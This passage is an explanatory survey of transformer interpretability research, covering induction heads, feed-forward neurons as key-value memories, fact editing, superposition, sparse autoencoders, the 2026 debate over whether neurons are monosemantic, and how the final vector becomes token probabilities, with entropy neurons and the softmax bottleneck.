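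Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs induction heads to learn everything else, which ablation after training can't show. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and, whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the same text, left the second token out of the loss, so training didn't reward the model for predicting it. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss. They then compared the model with a normally trained one on 34 tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt. The first row below counts heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the right token in repeated random text.

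| | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong induction heads, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Copying random tokens, early in training | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, examples never share the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can answer correctly by copying it. The last row shows the results when copying could not help in this way, and there the model that had hardly learned to copy did better than the ordinary one. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied as well as the ordinary model, so training on fewer tokens did not cause the effect.

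The token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model, as it had in 2022, but got worse during training in the other, even as that model learned the few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that a model could predict by copying, the jump disappeared and the two models scored about the same. Nearly a third of the tokens in ordinary text complete a pair that has occurred before, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects copying.

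Sabry and Belz did the opposite and mixed repeated strings of random tokens into the training text. In their smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained only on ordinary text did best on the few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection.

Induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still develop when training does not reward copying, but their model was small, had low accuracy and kept some weak induction heads. A function vector for capitals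 specifies only the task, so the model still has to get "Cairo" from its weights.

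## What do the feed-forward layers add, and can their neurons be read?

To answer "Cairo", the model needs information that exists only in its weights, and in most models the feed-forward layers hold the largest share of those. In each layer of the smallest GPT-2, the feed-forward matrices contain twice as many numbers as the attention matrices. At every position, the layer takes the vector x from the residual stream, after normalisation, and computes

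activation of neuron i: a_i = g(k_i · x + b_i)

output = Σ_i a_i v_i + c

Here k_i and v_i are the neuron's input and output vectors, b_i and c are trained constants, and g is a simple non-linear function. In GPT-2, g is a smoothed version of ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons in each layer.

The non-linear function lets a neuron respond to a combination. Suppose that k_i · x adds up how strongly the vector at "and" represents "coffee" and "cream", and that b_i is −1. With ReLU, the activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both are present with strength 1, and 0 if only one is. If the dot product of v_i with the unembedding vector of "sugar" is 2, an activation of 1 raises the logit of "sugar" by 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7. Without the non-linear function, "coffee" would have the same effect on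 the logit whether or not "cream" was present.

### Neurons as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) interpret the formula as a kind of memory, in which the vector k_i is a key that matches some pattern in the text and v_i is the value that the layer adds to the stream when the pattern occurs. They took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as texts that ended in the same word, while the upper layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as texts about television shows.

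The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to find its highest-scoring token. In the upper layers, this token matched the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly in up to 3.5% of cases. That rate is thousands of times higher than chance, but still low. The layer as a whole usually had a different highest-scoring token from any of its neurons, because its output adds up contributions from hundreds of active neurons.

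Most recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors:

a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (k_i · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor is a gate, which is close to zero when g_i · x is very negative and grows when g_i · x is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so a gated neuron can add or subtract a multiple of v_i. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and often describe them separately because different inputs can activate them.

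### Where is a fact stored?

If feed-forward layers work like memories, we should be able to find a fact in them. Meng, Bau and colleagues searched for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), using a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored all its activations. Then they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a small part of the stored activations, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

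Feed-forward outputs had a large effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here "Needle", while attention outputs had a large effect in later layers at the end of the prompt. This suggested that feed-forward layers add information about the Space Needle to the vector at its name, and that attention heads later move the relevant part to the last position.

Meng and colleagues then changed single facts by editing the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. Call this matrix W. It turns k, the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, into an output Wk. To get a new output v*, which they chose so that the model would give the new answer, they replaced W with

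W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C records which activations are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for other inputs. After such an edit, a model will place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question is reworded.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the edit worked because tracing had found where the fact was stored. They edited facts in many different layers and found that the strength of a layer's tracing result barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed. Edits also worked in layers where tracing had found little. One likely reason is that layers only add to the stream, so an edit anywhere before the attention heads read the subject's vector can add a new answer that outweighs the old one. Tracing may therefore correctly show where the information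 passes and still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

Later work on single neurons also found that facts are spread out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B named the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons carried out the intermediate step from the city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer.

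Removing knowledge is harder than redirecting it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The 3.6 patterns per neuron in Geva and colleagues' study are an example of polysemanticity, the problem that Olah and colleagues met in the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. For several years the leading explanation was superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed in very small networks how it can arise. Their model compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

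h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. At most two directions can be at right angles, but three can point to the corners of a triangle, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. With b = 0, the model recovers the following:

| Features present | h | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
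|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference in the other directions. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The benefit of the triangle therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present independently with probability p, always at strength 1, the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing p for the third gives an error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error whenever p is less than one third. At p = 0.01, its error is about 65 times smaller.

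Elhage and colleagues trained such models instead of choosing the directions by hand, and got the same behaviour. With five features and two dimensions, the model kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Most properties of text are rare (few passages are about Egypt or written in Python, for example), so it seemed plausible that language models do the same on a large scale. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of this carries over to real networks.

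In the example, the first coordinate of h is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so this one coordinate responds to three unrelated features. A neuron in a network with superposition would behave in much the same way. But a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. If a network represents just two features along the diagonals of a plane, both coordinates respond to both features, even though there are enough coordinates for each feature to have its own. So when researchers observe polysemanticity, superposition is only one possible cause.

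The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status in the basic design, because we could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same predictions. But the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are the best candidates for individual numbers in a Transformer that have a meaning of their own, if any do.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, reading them requires a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For an activation vector x, it computes

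f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The list f has many more entries than x, often tens of thousands or even millions. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours explanations with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

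The triangle shows why an SAE needs the penalty. The strengths (0, 1, 0) exactly reproduce the point for feature B, (−0.5, 0.87). The strengths (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) also reproduce it exactly, because the three directions add up to zero and adding 0.5 of each leaves the point unchanged. The penalty is 1 for the first set and 2.5 for the second, so training favors the first. Newer versions often drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

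For each token, the result is a short list of active features with their strengths. The features come without names, so a researcher, or more often another language model, reads the texts where a feature is strongest and writes a description of it.

A transcoder has almost the same formula as an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore replaces the layer's computation with a wider and sparser one, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point and leaves the layer between two such points unexplained. Researchers can take the dot product of an earlier feature's output direction and a later feature's input direction to see how strongly the two are connected, whatever the prompt. Transcoders that write to several layers are the basis of attribution graphs, which a later section covers.

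### What sparse autoencoders achieved

Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. A rater scored neurons and features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature got 12. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

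But an SAE only approximates the activations, and what it misses affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The model's predictions typically became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often understated this damage by reporting the loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the lower the loss already is, the more computing power it takes to reduce it further.

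The features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. A feature for words that begin with "s" may fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word already represents that information. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features and "dead" features, which never become active, as problems. SAEs can produce readable features from networks with random weights, which matters for how to test them.

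In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. Classifiers that used a few SAE features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. The result is evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available. It is weaker evidence against using them to explore a model when nobody knows in advance what to look for, which a probe cannot do.

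Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularize SAEs, has also changed direction. It used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that may help AI safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey attributes the change more to urgent needs than to any particular failure of SAEs.

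### Back to the neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons were as unreadable as the field had assumed. They measured how many units are needed to explain why Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They kept the neurons with the most influence on this choice and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at each position, preserved nearly all of the model's preference. SAE features did no better.

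Earlier work had favoured SAEs partly because it compared them with the coordinates of the layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons also introduce no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. The test is narrow, though, since anything that affects "is" and "are" equally cancels out.

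In October 2026, Cammarata argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

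The two figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL from sample texts, then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The 2026 audit checked whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. Better tools and newer models must explain some of the difference between the figures, but the change in what was measured probably explains a good part of it too.

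Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the neuron detects V-shaped outlines, such as a fox's face, a flame or the pointed front of a car, and round shapes such as wheels suppress it. 高 also describes an experiment that tests superposition. Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when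 they have too few neurons, those 10 should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead they stayed readable and covered broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, but early vision layers were always the most readable part of the network.

### What counts as one job?

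Cammarata judges a neuron by whether the things that activate it are related. The result depends heavily on who is judging, because people are good at finding connections between almost any two things. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many neurons as polysemantic and uses language models to sort the texts that activate each one into separate meanings. A system like this might count "diy" and an unrelated word containing "iy" as two meanings, where Cammarata would see one neuron with an offshoot.

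In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by tracing which earlier neurons produced each strong activation and which later neurons used it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

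They also tested descriptions written by AI agents. Using a description, another model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because most neurons respond to little random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

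Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron adds to the stream rather than what activates it. They translate its output vector into words with the Jacobian lens, a method covered in the section on middle layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but it promotes the same word in both cases. An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Judging neurons by their output, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

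That figure is lower than the others partly because the standard is more lenient. A gated neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, so it writes two unrelated concepts at once only if a single pole of that vector combines them. This standard may be enough for predicting what the model will say, but it isn't enough for detecting a particular kind of input, because the "John" neuron would activate for both hackers and evangelists.

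Some theory supports the idea that neurons specialise. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies feed-forward networks that learn from data with several clusters, each with its own rule. These clusters are tidier than those in real text. Many neurons came to respond mainly to one cluster, although nothing in the design required it. Gated neurons could make the learning more efficient.

### How much do weak activations matter?

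All of these counts depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks weak activations more often reveal responses to related concepts than to nonsense. When only strong activations are counted, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though the samples are small.

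In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng reached nearly the opposite conclusion for image networks. They found that a neuron's highest activations accounted for only a very small part of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often came from very different inputs. They suggest describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

Tigges and colleagues tested the importance of weak activations in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer is divided into many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. This may contradict the importance of weak activations less than it seems to, because keeping 320 neurons per layer for every token preserves far more activations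 than the handful of top examples people usually use to describe a neuron. Most of a neuron's effect could come from activations too weak to appear in those examples but strong enough to be kept in this test.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models and asked how many neurons each model needs if its loss may rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still goes up:

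| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the reply, inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert untouched because it is always switched on. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

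Most neurons could still have one main job, even if a model needs 286,000 of them. But nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction, so researchers would have to pick out the few hundred neurons that matter to a specific question, as Arora and colleagues did.

### What would settle it

Superposition in its strong form predicts that a neuron's uses are an arbitrary mixture, grouped only because they rarely occur together. Recursive generalization predicts that they are related. A fair test would sample each neuron's activations, including weak ones, in proportion to their effect on the output. Judges would then see some real sets of uses and some that combine uses from different neurons, without knowing which are which. If they couldn't tell them apart, the case for clean neurons would fail. If they could do so for nine neurons in ten, arbitrary packing would be hard to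 defend. Fournier and colleagues used the same kind of shuffling to test word analogies. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure but has not published it.

Practical tests give a partial answer. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had fallen short in a similar comparison at DeepMind. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and it required no extra training.

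Both sides could also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The smallest GPT-2 supports the first reason, since the 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers all write to a stream with 768 dimensions. Their output vectors would have to overlap there even if every neuron had exactly one job.

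## How does the last vector become a probability for every token?

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at "and", multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and applies the softmax.

### From vector to probabilities

Most recent models normalise a vector x with d entries by dividing it by its root mean square:

rms(x) = √( (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d )

GPT-2 uses an older version that first subtracts the average of the entries. Both versions also multiply each entry by a trained constant, which we can absorb into the unembedding matrix. If u_j is the unembedding vector of token j, its logit is then

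z_j = u_j · x / rms(x)

Take a made-up model whose vectors have only two entries, and suppose the final vector at "and" is (7, 1). Its root mean square is √(50/2) = 5, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). The softmax, now with a temperature T, gives

P(j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | (3, −1) | 4 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
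| milk | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| mercury | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At T = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 62.4, gives the probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "sugar" is 2 higher than the logit for "milk", so "sugar" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. A temperature of 2 halves all the differences, which reduces this ratio to e ≈ 2.7.

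The temperature is a setting of the program that runs the model, and users of many systems can change it. In the limit as it approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At high temperatures, the program is likely to draw an improbable token because the vocabulary contains so many of them. Suppose there are 50,000 other tokens with a logit of −10 each. Their combined probability is 3.5% at T = 1 but 97% at T = 2, where the next token would almost certainly be nonsense. Many programs therefore discard all but the most probable tokens before drawing one.

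### What the training loss rewards

The loss is minus the logarithm of the right token's probability. In the example, it is 0.13 if the next token is "sugar", 2.13 if it is "milk" and 5.13 if it is "mercury". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training text.

The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text, as with the Transformer that had no layers. If "sugar" follows a certain text 70% of the time and "milk" 30%, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that favors "sugar" more, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has an average loss of 0.76 because the loss is large whenever "milk" comes next.

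Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how close real models come to this. The study compared the predictions of Pythia models with counts from their training text, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The sample included many short and frequent strings, since almost any string of 20 or more tokens occurs only once. The distance was below 0.006 for a fifth of the sample, mostly fixed templates and pieces of code with one possible continuation.

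In many of the worst mismatches, the model's prediction is more reasonable than the counts. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the training text, so the counts give 100% to whatever followed it there, while the model spreads its probability over many sensible continuations. But Izzo also found large mismatches for frequent strings that have many real continuations. One piece of Java code ending just before a variable name occurs 14,151 times, yet the model's distance from the counts was still 0.79. Among frequent strings, the mismatch grew with the uncertainty in the text, though it was smaller for longer strings. Models of this size seem to reproduce a wide spread of possibilities poorly, even with thousands of examples.

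### Which component wrote the logit?

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each component added to a token's logit. A component's share is the dot product of its output with the token's unembedding vector, divided by rms(x). Suppose that three components produced the vector (7, 1):

| Component | Output | Share of "sugar" | Share of "milk" | Difference | Effect of removing it on the difference |
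|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "and" | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.14 |
| Attention head | (4, −1) | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −2.78 |
| Feed-forward layer | (2, 2) | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | +1.88 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |

The feed-forward layer raises the logit of "sugar" but raises that of "milk" more, which makes "sugar" less likely relative to "milk". Researchers therefore usually attribute the difference between two logits to the model's components.

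The last column shows how normalisation complicates attribution. If we remove the feed-forward layer's output, the final vector becomes (5, −1), and its root mean square falls from 5 to 3.6. The remaining contributions are then divided by a smaller number, so "sugar" leads by 3.88 instead of 2. Subtracting the attribution of −0.8 from the original lead gives only 2.8, because that attribution was calculated with the divisor fixed at 5.

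In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. On average, the attribution differed from the true direct effect by about half the size of a typical effect. They then removed normalisation from the model by replacing its divisors with constants, one layer at a time, and training briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero, as the algebra requires, and the model's predictions got only slightly worse. The altered models are therefore convenient to study, though they differ slightly from the original models that people wanted to explain.

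Individual shares can be wrong even when their total is correct. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the shares added up to within 0.04 of the true difference of 4.31 logits. But the shares in the table above add up exactly, and one of them is still wrong by more than half. *READ* (2026), which deals with a model for video, points out the extreme case of a component that only makes the final vector longer, without turning it, and so has no effect on the logits. If a fourth component added another (7, 1) to our vector, the logits would stay the same, yet the method would attribute half of the lead of "sugar" to that component. *READ* corrects for this by measuring how the normalised logit changes as each layer's output is gradually added.

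Even perfect direct attribution would cover only the last step. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a head that retrieves an answer gets no credit if its output raises the right logit only after a later feed-forward layer transforms it.

Within these limits, the method is useful for finding where in the model the answer is written. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied it to models that learn which label to give from examples in the prompt. Half of the direct effect on the choice of label came from 14 heads in a Qwen model and eight in SmolLM3, while 80% came from 46 and 45 heads, respectively. Most of this writing happened in the last six layers, in heads that copied information other heads had already collected. The final feed-forward layers pushed the choice towards whichever label had appeared most often.

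### Neurons that change confidence

Normalisation also lets a model change its confidence without changing its choice of token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained a group of neurons in the last layer that had puzzled earlier researchers. These neurons have large output vectors, so they seem to matter, but they hardly affect any logit directly.

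The unembedding matrix in the smallest GPT-2 gives about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions almost no effect on the logits. The puzzling neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. This makes the final vector longer, so normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink. If such a neuron doubled the root mean square in our example from 5 to 10, the logits would become 2, 1 and −0.5. The probabilities would be 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, the same as at a temperature of 2.

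Researchers call these entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_j P(j) ln P(j)

In the example it rises from 0.40 to 0.77. To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for entropy neurons. Direct logit attribution would have missed entropy neurons because it always holds the divisor fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B.

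One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a text repeats itself and the induction heads make the model very sure of the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues held the neuron at its average activation from before the repetition, the entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads returned the neuron's activation almost to its level before the repetition, so those heads help trigger it. Other entropy neurons had weaker effects, and a few slightly reduced the entropy.

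Token-frequency neurons, which the same study discovered, directly raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. When a model is very unsure, its prediction tends towards the overall frequencies of tokens, so "the" gets a much higher probability than "mercury". One neuron in Pythia 410M that lowers confidence suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the prediction closer to the overall frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

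Baroni and colleagues' models without normalisation provided an independent test of entropy neurons. Setting the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium to their average activation normally increases the loss, but it had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The neurons' lack of effect may not fully explain the overconfidence, since the other components also had to adapt to the removal of normalisation.

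Later work has found the mechanism in other forms. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports sparse autoencoder features that lie in the same neglected dimensions and change the entropy through normalisation. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) identifies entropy neurons in models of up to eight billion parameters, though in Llama 3 8B the neurons' output vectors are not unusually large.

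Tighidet and colleagues also tested what the neurons do when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". After they ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, its answer to this prompt changed from "English" to "Japanese". Such changes were rare. Among prompts where the model had given neither the learned answer nor the one in the prompt, ablation made it copy the prompt's answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were ablated. Among prompts where it had given the learned answer, the figures were 0.4% and 0.2%. Shrinking all logits equally can't change which one is highest, so these neurons probably also have a small direct effect on the logits.

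### Fifty thousand logits from 768 numbers

The smallest GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a vector with 768 entries, so it can't set them independently. The made-up model has the same problem on a small scale. Its unembedding vectors are related by u_sugar − u_milk + 2u_mercury = 0, so its logits always satisfy

z_sugar − z_milk + 2z_mercury = 0

whatever the final vector is. If "sugar" and "milk" have equal logits, the logit of "mercury" must be 0. Three probabilities that add up to one have only two degrees of freedom, so this rule alone excludes no distribution. But 50,257 probabilities have 50,256 degrees of freedom. If we list the logits for many different prompts in a table with one row per prompt, its rank is at most 768. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck.

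It restricts the model less than you might expect from the numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to put any token first and give it the right probability, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, imagine unembedding vectors of equal length that point in different directions around a circle. A final vector that points the same way as one of them has its largest dot product with that one, so the corresponding token comes first. But the model can't always get the whole distribution right at once.

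Trained unembedding vectors do differ in length, and Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the resulting geometry. The unembedding matrix divides the space of final vectors into regions with flat boundaries, one for each token, and a token has the highest logit anywhere inside its region. Without constant terms in the unembedding,

|x − u_j/2|² − |u_j|²/4 = |x|² − u_j · x

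The right-hand side is smallest for the token with the highest logit, since |x|² is the same for all tokens. That token therefore has the smallest squared distance from x to u_j/2 after subtracting an amount that grows with the length of u_j. Because of this subtraction, a final vector can be identical to one token's vector and still lie in another token's region. At x = (1, 0), a token with the vector (1, 0) has a logit of 1, but a token with the vector (3, 1) has a logit of 3.

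The regions also show why entropy neurons and temperature don't change which token is most probable. Without constant terms, each region is a cone that starts at the origin, so a vector stays in its region when it gets longer or shorter. Some tokens may have no region. For example, if a token's vector lies exactly halfway between two others, its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the single most probable token.

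The bottleneck doesn't seem to be the main reason models don't match the frequencies in their training text. Izzo fitted a table of logits directly to the frequencies for about 84,000 strings, without a Transformer. The table had a rank of 2,560, the width of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and it fit the frequencies far better than even the largest trained model did. A table for all the strings in the training text might be harder to fit at this rank, so the test doesn't rule out a role for the bottleneck.

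Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs during training. At each position, the loss produces a correction for every logit, but the unembedding matrix compresses these corrections into a vector as wide as the residual stream before they reach the rest of the network. In five model families, this compression removed 95–99% of the correction's size. To measure the effect on training, they trained models with the same layers but limited each model's output to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after about 11 billion.

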